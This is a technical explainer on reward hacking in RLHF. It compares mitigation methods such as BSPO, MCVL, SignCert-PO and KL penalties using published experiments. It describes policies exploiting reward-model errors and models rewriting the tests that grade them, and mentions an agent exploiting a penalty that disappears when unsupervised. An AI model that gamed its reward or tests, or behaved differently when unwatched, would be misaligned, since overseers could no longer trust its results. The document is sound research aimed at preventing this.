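$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(R(x,y_w)-R(x,y_l)\big) \;-\; \alpha\,\log \pi_{\text{data}}(a_t\mid s_t)$$

The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The second, weighted by $\alpha = 0.01$, trains the network to predict the next token of the responses in the preference data. The combined network predicted preferences about as accurately as ordinary reward models of the same size, and it adds almost no overhead to PPO.

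### Is the reward model less accurate on unsupported responses?

In three ordinary PPO training runs with different random seeds, Dai and colleagues paired each response the policy wrote with the starting model's response to the same prompt. They then checked how often the proxy reward model agreed with the gold model about which response was better.

| Run | Agreement on supported responses | Agreement on unsupported responses |
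|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.91% | 58.10% |
| 2 | 71.56% | 62.25% |
| 3 | 74.81% | 59.01% |

The main text reports only the first run, which has the largest gap. The average gap is 14 percentage points. On supported responses, the proxy was about as accurate as on its own test set, while on unsupported ones it was not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

Unfamiliar tokens may not explain the whole gap. Unsupported responses became more common as training went on, and by then the policy had also had more training in which to exploit the proxy's other errors. Longer responses are also more likely to contain an unsupported token. If each token has a 0.1% chance of being unsupported, about 10% of 100-token responses contain at least one, compared with 39% of 500-token responses. Under ordinary PPO, responses grew almost to the maximum length, so the unsupported group probably contained many of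 the overlong responses that reward models are known to overrate.

### The modified Bellman operator

A Bellman operator is a rule for updating value estimates. The standard one sets the value of a token to its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what the policy will write next, where $s'$ is the text with the token added:

$$\mathcal{T}^{\pi}Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\big[Q(s',a')\big]$$

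BSPO uses this rule for supported tokens and gives all other tokens the lowest possible value:

$$\mathcal{T}^{\pi}_{\text{data}}\,Q(s,a) = \mathcal{T}^{\pi}Q(s,a)\ \text{ if } \pi_{\text{data}}(a\mid s)>0, \qquad Q_{\min}\ \text{ otherwise}$$

In the theory, $Q_{\min} = r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$, the return from receiving the lowest reward at every step forever. A language model receives its score only once, so in practice any constant below the lowest score works, and the main experiments used −15.

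PPO's critic predicts the value of a piece of text, not of a token. This makes little difference, because adding a given token to a given text always produces the same new text. BSPO can therefore attach the low value to the text that ends in the unsupported token. With $\epsilon$ for a small threshold, the critic's target is

$$\hat V(s_t) = r_t + \gamma V_\phi(s_{t+1})\ \text{ if } \pi_{\text{data}}(a_{t-1}\mid s_{t-1})>\epsilon, \qquad V_{\min}\ \text{ otherwise}$$

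where $a_{t-1}$ is the last token of $s_t$. The reward, GAE and the clipped policy update stay as they are in PPO.

### From an unsupported token to the policy update

Suppose the critic predicts 2 throughout a response, and the policy samples an unsupported token in the middle. The first time this happens, the token receives no penalty, because PPO computes advantages from the critic's existing predictions. The critic then trains on a target of −15 for the text ending in that token.

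Once the critic has learned this, its prediction drops from 2 to −15 whenever the policy writes the token in a similar place. The one-step error there is −17. If the next token is supported, the target after it is an ordinary one again, so the prediction climbs back to 2 and the next one-step error is +17. GAE multiplies this second error by λ and adds it to the first, which leaves the unsupported token with a penalty of

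$$-17 + 17\lambda = -17\,(1-\lambda)$$

In practice, value flattening might prevent the prediction from recovering immediately. If the prediction stayed at −15 for $m$ positions, the penalty would be $-17(1-\lambda^m)$.

| λ | Penalty if the prediction recovers after one token | Penalty if it recovers after ten tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.99 | −0.17 | −1.6 |
| 0.95 | −0.85 | −6.8 |
| 0 | −17 | −17 |

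At λ = 1, the critic is only a baseline, so BSPO cannot discourage unsupported tokens on average. At λ = 0.95, a penalty of 0.85 would outweigh the padding bonus of 0.4 in the earlier example, but not a false bonus of several points. Dai and colleagues do not list λ or γ among their settings, so the size of the penalty in their experiments is unknown.

The modified target has two side effects. First, the token after the unsupported one gets an advantage about 17 points higher than usual, whichever token it is. By the baseline proof this averages out, but it adds noise. Second, the low value spreads to earlier text. If the next token has a 1% chance of being unsupported, the value of the text before it falls from 2 to $0.99 \times 2 - 0.01 \times 15 = 1.83$. The critic therefore also assigns lower values to openings that tend to lead to unsupported tokens, until the policy stops writing those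 tokens after them.

### Why this can correct errors that an ordinary critic cannot

To counteract a systematic error in the reward model, a critic has to mispredict the proxy reward where that reward is wrong. BSPO deliberately trains its critic to predict low values for text unlike the reward model's training data. Suppose the reward model gives a score of 3 to both a sound answer and a string of odd symbols that it overrates. An ordinary critic learns to predict 3 for both. BSPO's critic learns to predict −15 when the symbols appear, because the training data contain nothing like them.

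This information indicates how far to trust a score, but not what the correct score would be. BSPO therefore treats an unfamiliar response the same way whether the reward model scores it too high or too low.

A developer could also use this information without the critic, by subtracting a fixed amount from the reward for each unsupported token. This would also work at λ = 1 and in GRPO. Dai and colleagues did not include such a baseline, so their experiments do not show that the value function is the best place for the penalty. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward in RLHF* instead fine-tunes the reward model itself to give cautious scores.

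### What the theorems guarantee

Dai and colleagues first prove that repeatedly applying the modified operator converges to the same values from any initial estimates, because each application multiplies the remaining error by at most γ. Every unsupported token then has a value of exactly $Q_{\min}$. A supported token has at most its ordinary value, and can have less because an unsupported token may follow it.

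A policy that always picks the token with the highest of these values uses only supported tokens. No unsupported token can then follow a supported one, so the penalty no longer changes the values of supported tokens, whereas a KL penalty or a cautious ensemble continues to affect them. Each later update improves the policy until it reaches the best one that uses only supported tokens.

"Best" here means the highest proxy reward. The theorem doesn't cover the gold reward, and the best supported policy will exploit any error that the reward model makes on supported text.

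The theorems also assume a discount factor below 1, exact values for every partial response, exact knowledge of which tokens have zero probability, and updates that switch directly to the highest-valued token. PPO with neural networks only approximates the last three. The convergence proof also assumes that every partial response has positive probability, which is impossible for a policy that always picks a single token. Standard policy iteration arguments can fill this gap if each update covers every partial response, including those the policy never generates.

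### Choosing the threshold

A language model gives every token a probability above zero, so every token would count as supported under the strict definition. BSPO therefore treats a token as unsupported if its estimated probability is at most one in 10,000. Thresholds of one in 100,000 and one in a million also worked, but the policy improved more slowly with one in 1,000 or one in 10 million. The researchers suggest that the higher threshold rejects acceptable tokens and the lower one misses unfamiliar ones.

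The exact low value mattered less. When the lowest reward was −10, training went much the same way whether the critic's target for unsupported text was −10, −15, −20 or −25. Perhaps a policy needs only a small push to drop tokens it rarely uses anyway.

### The gold-and-proxy experiments

Dai and colleagues' main experiments follow Gao and colleagues' design. They trained a gold model from Llama3-8B on 57,000 comparisons from the UltraFeedback dataset, then used it to relabel 30,000 examples for training three proxies: GPT-2-large (774 million parameters), TinyLlama (1.1 billion) and ShearedLlama (2.7 billion). The policy was Alpaca-7B.

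The researchers compared BSPO with five other methods:

- ordinary PPO without a KL penalty
- PPO with a KL penalty
- constrained PPO, which holds the proxy reward near the level at which the gold reward began to fall in trial runs
- an ensemble of four reward models that lowers the score when they disagree
- an ensemble of four that uses the lowest score

With all three proxies, BSPO's gold reward rose along with its proxy reward and ended higher than any other method's. Most of the other methods over-optimised. With the largest proxy, BSPO also had the highest win rate against the starting model. The paper gives these results in graphs, without listing the values.

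The researchers also plotted gold reward against KL divergence from the starting model, the test suggested earlier for VRPO. BSPO's gold reward kept rising at divergences where the gold reward of PPO with a KL penalty was already falling, so BSPO evidently did more than slow the policy's movement away from the starting model.

The number of unsupported tokens per response rose sharply in the methods that over-optimised and stayed low under BSPO. This fits the proposed mechanism but does not confirm it, since BSPO penalises those tokens directly. Responses from ordinary PPO and the ensemble that penalises disagreement also approached the maximum length, while BSPO's stayed moderately long.

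The training runs used a sampling temperature of 1.2, which may have made the problem worse than usual. This temperature flattens the policy's probabilities, so a token with a probability of one in 100,000 can appear about seven times as often. If the other methods used the same temperature, their samples contained more unfamiliar text than they would have at the usual temperature of 1.

BSPO still did best when the researchers corrupted 15% of the labels used to train the 1.1-billion-parameter proxy, although every method's gold reward fell. It also did best on AlpacaFarm, a smaller dataset on which PPO and the lowest-score ensemble over-optimised sooner. Responses from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on the preference pairs without a reward model, won 62% of comparisons with PPO's but only 26% with BSPO's.

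### A language model in place of human judges

For a more realistic test, Dai and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on UltraFeedback's original labels and used GPT-4o in place of human judges to compare the resulting policies. The table shows the percentage of comparisons each policy won against the starting model.

| Method | After 79 steps | After 158 steps |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 50.8 | 46.8 |
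| Lowest score of an ensemble | 53.2 | 51.8 |
| BSPO | 57.5 | 61.5 |

After 158 steps, BSPO won 63.1% of direct comparisons against PPO and 56.8% against the ensemble. The proxy reward rose throughout for all three methods.

The percentages in the table are consistent with 252 comparisons each, which would mean a standard error of about three points. BSPO's improvement on the starting model is clearly larger than that. PPO's fall from 50.8% to 46.8%, which the paper describes as severe, could easily be due to chance. The test is therefore better evidence that BSPO produces good policies than that it prevents over-optimisation, because there may have been little over-optimisation to prevent.

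### An independent test

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) compared BSPO with several other methods, including their own SignCert-PO, which gives less weight to responses whose advantage would change sign if the reward model were slightly different. They found no public code for BSPO, so they wrote their own version and tried thresholds from one in 10,000 to one in a million. The table shows how often each policy's responses beat reference answers, according to the gold model.

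| Task and model | Start | Dr. GRPO | BSPO | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 40.4 | 60.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 78.3 | 66.0 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 50.0 | 72.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 63.1 | 91.2 |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 31.3 | 48.6 |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 43.8 | 50.8 |

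BSPO beat Dr. GRPO, whose only protection is a KL penalty, in four of the six settings. With Qwen2.5 1.5B, BSPO produced the best summaries of any method tested, but with the two larger models its summaries were 14 and 27 points worse than Dr. GRPO's. On AlpacaFarm, BSPO finished below the starting model at both sizes, whereas in Dai and colleagues' own AlpacaFarm experiment it improved throughout.

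With the larger models, Dr. GRPO improved greatly without restricting the policy, so the reward model was probably accurate enough on unfamiliar summaries, and keeping the policy close to the reward model's training data probably gave up real gains. With the smallest model, Dr. GRPO did over-optimise, reaching 55.8% during training before falling to 21.0%. Stopping it at its peak would still have produced a better policy than BSPO's final one.

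These results are weaker evidence about BSPO than the size of the differences suggests. The last four BSPO results in the table come from single runs, and the reimplementation may differ from the original in ways that affect the results, such as the value of λ. The test also had no ordinary PPO baseline, so a difference between BSPO and Dr. GRPO could come from having a critic at all rather than from the penalty on unsupported tokens.

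### Errors in familiar text

BSPO does not protect against reward-model errors on text similar to the training data. In the table of agreement rates, the proxy was still wrong on 24% to 28% of the comparisons involving supported responses. If padded answers were common in the data, BSPO would not reduce a reward bonus for padding at all.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a case of this kind. A reward model had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies, and the policy exploited this until training collapsed. Apologies consist of ordinary words, so BSPO would probably have accepted them. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that BSPO assumes a well-trained reward model.

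Checking one token at a time can also miss responses that are unfamiliar as a whole. A response of 200 tokens, each with a probability of one in 1,000, passes the threshold at every token, but its overall probability is $10^{-600}$. The check would probably miss repetition too, because once a sentence has appeared several times in a row, a language model usually gives a high probability to another copy, even if no response in the training data repeats itself this way.

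### Unfamiliar prompts and unusual answers

The behaviour policy depends on the prompt as well as the response. Dai and colleagues point out that the reward model may not be reliable for any response to a prompt unlike those in the preference data. The network that estimates the behaviour policy may still assign high probabilities to any fluent continuation of such a prompt. BSPO would then not penalise responses that the reward model cannot score reliably.

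BSPO also penalises good answers that contain unusual words. Suppose the right answer to a medical question is a rare drug whose name has an estimated probability of one in 20,000. The critic's target after that name is −15, the same as after a string of nonsense. This penalty matters more when the policy is much better than the models that wrote the training responses, because its best answers are more likely to contain something new. The theorems guarantee only the best policy within the support, so they do not rule out this problem.

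One way to loosen the restriction is to update the reward model as the policy changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) retrains it at intervals on the existing comparisons, giving more weight to responses that the current policy is likely to write. This requires knowing how probable each response was under the policy that wrote it. Ono and colleagues, three of whom had also developed this technique, tested it in a single run with Pythia 1B. It raised Dr. GRPO's win rate from 21.0% to 57.6%, compared with 40.4% for BSPO. Reweighting can make the reward model more accurate on the data most relevant to the current policy, but it adds no judgements about responses that the data do not cover.

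## Can value and advantage estimates reveal reward hacking during training?

BSPO changes what the critic predicts. Other methods use value or advantage estimates to check an update before applying it. Modification-Considering Value Learning (MCVL) rejects an experience if learning from it would lead to behaviour that scores lower under the agent's current estimates. SignCert-PO weakens or reverses an update if a small change in the reward model would flip its direction. Greedy-Advantage-Aware RLHF, proposed in a 2024 forum post, discourages tokens with unusually high advantages. Each method reduced reward hacking in its own tests. But MCVL and SignCert-PO cannot detect an error that the reward model makes confidently, and Greedy-Advantage-Aware RLHF cannot distinguish such an error from a token that really is excellent.

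### Judging a change by current goals

MCVL builds on theoretical work about agents that can modify themselves. Suppose a robot that values stacking boxes could rewire itself to value pressing buttons instead. The new goal would be easy to satisfy, but the robot would stack fewer boxes. If it judged the change by its current goal, it would therefore refuse.

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) traces this principle, known as current utility optimisation, through earlier work. Schmidhuber (2003) described the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change serves its current objective. Yudkowsky (2011) and Hibbard (2012) discussed the principle as a safety measure. Everitt and colleagues (2021) gave conditions under which an agent that optimises its current reward has no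 incentive to tamper with the reward. None of this work tested the principle in practice.

MCVL applies it to learning by treating each new experience as a proposed modification to the agent, because training on that experience changes what the agent will do.

### How MCVL vets an experience

MCVL works with off-policy learners, which store their experiences in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it. An experience consists of a state, an action, the reward and the next state. The agent has a value function that predicts the value of each action, and a reward model that learns to predict the rewards the environment pays. Together they score a run of $n$ steps. With $\hat r_t$ for the predicted reward at step $t$ and $\hat q$ for the value predicted at the end of the run, the score is

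$$\hat r_0 + \gamma\,\hat r_1 + \dots + \gamma^{n-1}\,\hat r_{n-1} + \gamma^n\,\hat q$$

For each new experience, the algorithm then takes these steps:

1. It compares the observed reward with the reward model's prediction. If they nearly agree, it stores the experience without further checks.
2. Otherwise, it copies the agent twice and trains both copies for the same number of updates, one on the existing buffer and the other with the new experience added.
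3. It runs both copies from the same starting states and scores them with the original reward model and value function.
4. It stores the experience if the copy that learned from it scores at least as well as the other. If not, it discards the experience and restarts the episode.

One test environment, Box Moving, is a small grid where the agent should push a box up by stepping on arrows. The agent first trains in a safe version. In the full version, a cell at the bottom pays an extra 5 points, but collecting them repeatedly also pushes the box down. When the agent first receives the 5 points, the reward model has not predicted them, so the check begins. After 500 updates, the copy trained with this experience heads for the bottom cell, while the other copy keeps pushing the box up. The original reward model predicts no reward for the bottom cell, so the first copy scores lower and the algorithm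 discards the experience.

The check can accept experiences with surprising rewards. When the researchers moved the 5 points to the top cell, where collecting them does not interfere with the task, MCVL accepted every experience and learned the best policy. A simpler rule that discarded every experience with a surprising reward never reached the best policy in the full version, because it also threw away useful information.

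The long forecast is necessary because comparing the agent before and after a single update did not reliably prevent hacking. One update hardly changes behaviour, and by the time behaviour did change, the reward model and value function had already learned to favour the hack.

### Seven tasks and a revealing baseline

Opryshko and colleagues tested MCVL in four gridworlds and on three simulated robots, with ten runs per task. They compared it with an "Oracle", a standard learner trained on the true reward. MCVL performed about as well as the Oracle on every task, while standard learners trained on the flawed reward exploited it.

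The researchers also tested a much simpler method. They froze the reward model after the initial training and trained the policy on the model's predictions instead of the observed rewards, without checking experiences.

| Task | Flaw in the reward | Frozen reward model without the check |
|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | A cell at the bottom pays 5 points | Matches the Oracle |
| Absent Supervisor | The penalty for a forbidden shortcut disappears when nobody is watching | Collapses |
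| Tomato Watering | A bucket makes every tomato look watered | Exploits the flaw |
| Rocks and Diamonds | A switch makes unwanted rocks pay 10 points | Matches the Oracle |
| Reacher (robot arm) | Holding still in one small region pays 50 points | Matches the Oracle |
| Ant (four-legged robot) | Hard impacts at speed pay a bonus | Matches the Oracle on average |
| HalfCheetah (two-legged robot) | Running with the front end low pays a bonus | Matches the Oracle |

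On five of the seven tasks, a reward model trained before the agent found the hack was enough by itself. The Tomato Watering comparison does not fairly test the check, because MCVL scored its copies in a simulator that tracked which tomatoes were really watered. Only Absent Supervisor clearly shows a benefit from the check. Without the check, nine of the ten runs did worse than the worst Oracle run.

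The frozen baseline resembles RLHF. In one of its Ant runs, the policy exploited errors in the frozen reward model until the predicted return was far above anything achievable, while true performance collapsed.

Opryshko and colleagues also calculated whether a penalty for moving away from the pretrained policy could replace MCVL. They found that in every Rocks and Diamonds run, no penalty strength ranked the intended behaviour above both the hack and the pretrained policy, because a penalty strong enough to rule out the hack also ruled out the improvement over the pretrained policy.

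### What the guarantee requires

Suppose that MCVL's score for any policy is within $\epsilon$ of the policy's true return. The difference between two scores is then wrong by at most $2\epsilon$. MCVL therefore always rejects an experience that would lower the true return by more than $2\epsilon$, and never rejects one that would raise it by more than $2\epsilon$. With exact simulation and unlimited test runs, the error satisfies

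$$\epsilon \le \big(1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{n-1}\big)\,e_{\text{reward}} + \gamma^n\,e_{\text{value}}$$

Here $e_{\text{reward}}$ and $e_{\text{value}}$ are the largest errors of the reward model and the value function, measured against the intended reward. Most of the gridworld experiments used $\gamma = 0.95$ and $n = 30$, which makes the bound $15.7\,e_{\text{reward}} + 0.21\,e_{\text{value}}$. Rewards lay between −1 and 1, so returns lay between −20 and 20. If the reward model is never wrong by more than 0.05 and the value function by more than 1, MCVL catches every experience that would lower the true return by more than 2. But if the reward model is wrong by 1 for even one action in one state, the guarantee covers only drops of more than about 32, out of a possible 40.

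This is a worst case, in which a policy encounters the error at every step. Opryshko and colleagues expect the real error to be smaller, because the same evaluator scores both copies and its mistakes largely cancel. Such cancellation is plausible for mistakes that affect both copies, but it does not help when only one copy visits the overrated state, as happens in reward hacking.

The guarantee also applies to one experience at a time. A long series of accepted experiences could each lower the true return slightly.

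The evaluator needs a starting dataset without hacking, because without one it can't distinguish a hack from progress. The researchers collected this data from safe versions of the gridworlds, with the flaw removed, and from random robot movements, which almost never trigger the bonuses. In Box Moving, 300 training steps in the safe version were enough for every run to avoid the hack, but without any such training MCVL did no better than the standard learner. Detection also became less reliable when the full version looked different from the safe one. In Absent Supervisor, raising the number of supervisors on screen from one to ten didn't change the task, but it made the reward model's predictions inaccurate.

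### Obstacles to using MCVL on language models

Opryshko and colleagues did not test MCVL on language models, and nobody else seems to have done so. The main obstacle is that in RLHF the reward comes from the reward model. If the same model also served as the evaluator, its prediction would always equal the observed reward, so the check would never start. Even if it did, the evaluator would score the copy that had learned the hack higher.

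MCVL would need a separate evaluator trained on responses known to be free of hacking. Such responses would be hard to find for errors like a bonus for length, because the bias can already be present in the first human comparisons. The method better suits rewards that an agent can tamper with, as in Khalifa and colleagues' experiment, where models rewrote the test that graded them. In that case, a developer could train the evaluator on honest solutions before giving the model access to the test.

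The computation required is another obstacle. MCVL slowed training on the simulated robots by a factor of 1.8 to 4.2, even though it checked only surprising rewards. One check for the Ant robot takes 20,000 updates of small networks and 200,000 simulated steps. By comparison, Ono and colleagues tested SignCert-PO in runs of at most 2,000 updates, with networks of a billion parameters or more. PPO and GRPO also have no replay buffer, since they generate new responses for each batch and then discard them. MCVL would have to be adapted to check whole batches, or to isolate the effect of one response in some other way.

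Simulation, at least, would be easy for plain text, though not for agents that use tools or browse the web.

Some methods for language models can forecast an update with less compute. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) estimates how much each response influences PPO training and uses these scores to filter out responses with spurious reasoning. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) forecasts whole training runs with a small simulator. For each programming problem, the simulator tracks the probabilities that the policy will answer correctly, hack the test or do neither. It learns from past runs how rewarded responses to one problem change these probabilities on other problems.

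Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then used it to predict when hacking would reach half of all responses in eight training set-ups for a 4-billion-parameter model. The predicted median was off by 11% on average, compared with 24% for an estimate based on five real runs of the same set-up. Using the simulator to choose the order of the training problems also roughly doubled the time before hacking took over. But the simulator learns from runs in which a detector has already labelled the hacks, so it can predict when a known hack will spread, whereas MCVL is meant to catch hacks that nobody has labelled.

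### When would an update change direction?

In SignCert-PO, Ono and colleagues calculate how much the reward model would have to change to flip the sign of a response's advantage, which would reverse the direction of the update. The method doesn't need a forecast or a trusted dataset.

The last layer of a reward model usually computes the score as $R = w\cdot h + b$, where $h$ is a list of features that the rest of the network extracts from the response, and $w$ and $b$ are learned weights. Dr. GRPO subtracts the average score of the group, so $b$ cancels and the advantage of response $j$ is

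$$A_j = w\cdot(h_j-\bar h)$$

where $\bar h$ is the group's average feature list. Changing $w$ by $\delta$ changes this advantage by $\delta\cdot(h_j-\bar h)$. If $\delta$ has length $\epsilon$, the advantage can change by at most $\epsilon\,\|h_j-\bar h\|$. The smallest change that flips the sign therefore has length

$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\|h_j-\bar h\|}$$

SignCert-PO replaces each advantage with its worst case over all changes of length up to $\epsilon$:

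$$\tilde A_j = A_j\left(1-\frac{\epsilon}{\Delta_j}\right)$$

In a made-up group of four responses with $\epsilon = 0.2$, this gives:

| Response | Advantage | Distance from the average features | Change needed to flip the sign | New advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, fairly typical | +1.0 | 2 | 0.5 | +0.6 |
| Slightly above average | +0.2 | 2 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| High score, very unusual | +1.0 | 10 | 0.1 | −1.0 |
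| Poor | −2.2 | 8 | 0.275 | −0.6 |

The method thus reverses some updates instead of just weakening them. For each batch, it sets $\epsilon$ to reverse the updates for a chosen share of the responses, between 10% and 50% in the experiments. The reward model has already computed the features, so the method adds negligible computation.

### What SignCert-PO detects

Ono and colleagues compared SignCert-PO with BSPO and other methods, and SignCert-PO had the highest win rate in five of the six settings. The closest competitor was usually AdvPO, which optimises a pessimistic version of the reward and needs the reward model's training data. AdvPO came within three points of SignCert-PO in three settings. The gap was larger with the Pythia 1B model (60.0% against 47.0%), and SignCert-PO also came first there when a language model from another family judged the summaries.

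Responses with a larger flip distance were more likely to have the same advantage sign under the gold model. The share of responses with the wrong sign grew during ordinary Dr. GRPO training but stayed substantially lower under SignCert-PO.

Most of the benefit, however, seems to come from giving less weight to responses with small advantages. The responses that lost the most weight had advantages close to zero, but they were about as far from the average features as other responses. A variant that used only the size of the advantage reached 54.3%, compared with 21.0% for Dr. GRPO. That gain is about 85% of SignCert-PO's gain over Dr. GRPO.

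The result also depends heavily on the share of updates reversed. The table gives win rates for summaries:

| Share reversed | Pythia 1B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| None (Dr. GRPO) | 21.0 | 66.9 |
| 10% | 20.3 | 66.0 |
| 20% | 30.1 | 65.1 |
| 30% | 49.8 | 63.7 |
| 40% | 60.0 | 60.1 |
| 50% | 53.4 | 53.6 |

Reversing 40% of the updates nearly tripled the win rate of one model and lowered that of the other by seven points. The researchers chose the share of updates to reverse, and the settings of the competing methods, by win rate under the gold model, which a developer would not have in practice. The developer can't rely on the reward model's accuracy as a guide either, because a policy can stay where the reward model is accurate simply by learning less. With Qwen2.5 1.5B, reversing half of the updates raised the reward model's average agreement with the gold model from 66% to 72%, while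 the policy got worse.

SignCert-PO did not replace the KL penalty either. With a very small penalty of 0.001, the gold reward collapsed with or without it.

The calculation changes only the last layer of the reward model, so it overstates how much the rewards can change before an advantage's sign flips if the rest of the network is also wrong. It also misses large errors in the scores. If a bad response falsely scores 10 and three others score 1, 0.5 and 0, the average is about 2.9 and the other three all get negative advantages. The bad response's advantage is large, so its sign appears secure unless the response has very unusual features.

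All the experiments used group averages. Ono and colleagues sketch a version for PPO that changes only the final reward and keeps the critic's predictions fixed. In practice, training with a different reward model would eventually change the critic too.

### Penalising tokens that look too good

The 2024 forum post treats a very large advantage as a sign of possible reward hacking. It argues that a few tokens should rarely change the quality of a text much, so a token that sharply raises the predicted reward is probably exploiting a flaw. At each position, the algorithm takes the policy's most probable next token and measures how much the critic's prediction would rise if the policy wrote it. If the rise is far above the average advantage of sampled tokens, an extra term in the update makes the token less likely.

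The test used GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, and a single prompt about existential philosophers. A classifier rewarded positive sentiment with scores from about −0.5 to 0.5, but any response containing "Nietzsche" scored 1. Across 50 policies trained with each method, "Nietzsche" appeared in 85% of responses with ordinary PPO and 26% with the new penalty. Classifier scores without the bonus were about the same for both methods, so the penalty reduced the exploit without improving the text's sentiment.

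The penalty may have partly delayed reward hacking rather than prevented it. Near the end of training, the penalised policies also began to earn rewards that only the bonus can explain, and they had moved less far from the starting model than the unpenalised ones. Training with the algorithm took 1.5 to 2.4 times as long. One commenter objected that the planted flaw was a single token, which is exactly what the algorithm is designed to detect, and suggested a gold-and-proxy experiment instead. No such test seems to have followed.

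The post also reported that policies that had learned to hack sat on sharper peaks, where a small change in the network's weights caused a large drop in the training objective. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea on a larger scale by penalising the squared length of the policy gradient, which steers training towards flatter peaks. In one experiment, a small language model graded answers to mathematics problems. A 1.5-billion-parameter policy trained without protection exploited this grader, and its true accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. Accuracy instead rose to 55.5% when training used a KL penalty and to 67.8% when it used the gradient penalty.

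In a similar run with a smaller policy, the gradient grew as hacking began. Developers could watch for this growth without a gold reward. But Ackermann and colleagues warn that the reward may also have flat peaks in the wrong place, which would make the gradient misleading. A bonus that rises steadily with length might produce such a peak.

### When the evaluator is wrong too

Each method can fail when the estimate it relies on contains the same error as the reward:

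| Method | What it relies on | What happens if that is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MCVL | A reward model and value function trained on data without hacking | It accepts hacks that they overrate and may reject real improvements |
| SignCert-PO | The reward model's firm preferences | It leaves confident errors in place and may reverse correct but weak preferences |
| Greedy-Advantage-Aware RLHF | Large jumps in the critic's prediction as a sign of hacking | It misses gradual exploits and discourages tokens that deserve the jump |

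In the earlier example, where the reward model gives padding a 0.4-point bonus, an MCVL evaluator trained on the same comparisons would have learned the bonus too, so it would accept responses that teach the policy to pad. SignCert-PO would weaken the bonus only if the reward model's preference for padding were less firm than many of its other preferences in the batch. The 2024 method might penalise the token that begins the padding, but only if the critic's prediction jumped there, and it would also penalise the start of a useful explanation for the same reason.

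Distinguishing reward hacking from real task success requires a signal that does not come from the reward. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) uses one in programming tasks where models can rewrite the tests. It computes a score for shortcut-taking from the model's hidden states. Before the policy learns from the responses, the method uses this score to reduce the advantage of those that hack. It therefore depends on how well the score detects shortcuts, including those that appear only later in training.

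## Is it better to repair the reward than the value function?

For systematic errors, repairing the reward is better if the developer knows something about where the reward is wrong. Removing a false bonus from the reward removes it from training too. A critic can offset the bonus only when λ is below 1, and only by mispredicting the reward in the right places. But several popular changes to the reward add no information about its errors. They weaken the policy's incentive to score highly, which reduces the influence of false bonuses but also of some deserved ones.

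### The KL penalty

With a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy that training could reach has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(R(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

An extra $d$ points of reward multiplies a response's odds by $e^{d/\beta}$. Suppose the starting model pads half of its answers and the reward model adds 0.4 for padding. At β = 1 the best policy pads 60% of the time, and at β = 0.1 it pads 98% of the time. A deserved bonus of 0.4 for a useful explanation would have the same effect, so the penalty cannot reduce one without equally reducing the other. At β = 0.02, InstructGPT's setting, the odds would grow by a factor of nearly 500 million. With such a weak penalty, the policy's distance from the starting model probably depends more on when training stops than on β.

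*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* used PPO to train a chat model, Gemma2-2B, against a reward model that was right on about 70% of test comparisons. Raising the KL penalty coefficient β from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the proxy reward but raised the policy's win rate against the starting model, as judged by DeepSeek-V3. Capping the reward had a similar effect.

Other experiments show that the strength of the KL penalty matters. In Ackermann and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty turned a collapse in accuracy into an 18-point gain, but in Ono and colleagues' runs, a penalty of 0.001 did not prevent collapse. Gao and colleagues found the penalty no better than stopping training early. In theory, it may fail altogether if the reward errors are heavy-tailed.

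### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble scores each response with several reward models and combines the results, usually by taking the average or the minimum. This might help because some errors are specific to one model. In *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023), optimising a policy against one reward model did not reliably raise its score under another model trained on the same data. Ensembles reduced over-optimisation, and they worked better when their members came from separate pretraining runs than when only the fine-tuning differed. They did not end reward hacking, because some errors appeared in every member.

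The arithmetic of averaging explains this limit. If each member's error has a shared part with variance $s^2$ and an independent part with variance $\sigma^2$, the average of $m$ members has an error variance of

$$s^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{m}$$

Suppose each part of the error has the same variance as quality, and a developer picks the best of 100 responses as in the earlier example. The chosen response's quality is 1.4 standard deviations above average with one reward model, 1.7 with four and 1.8 with an unlimited number, compared with 2.5 for a perfect judge. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) similarly proves that, as the ensemble grows, a trained policy converges to the one that best fits the members' average reward, including any bias they share.

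Later methods made ensembles cheaper or more cautious. Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, attached several heads to a single network, each predicting a score and its uncertainty. The head with the lowest uncertainty supplies the main reward, and the training objective mixes this with the worst case over all the heads:

$$J = \lambda_{\text{mix}}\,J_{\text{main}} + (1-\lambda_{\text{mix}})\,J_{\text{worst}}$$

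In a toy problem with eight prompts and eight possible responses, an ordinary reward model was wrong despite perfect labels, because the comparisons covered too few responses. Adding three reward models trained with other random seeds, with a mixing weight of 0.4, produced the best possible policy. Those models were separate networks, and heads that share one network may have more errors in common, given that Eisenstein and colleagues found separate pretraining helpful.

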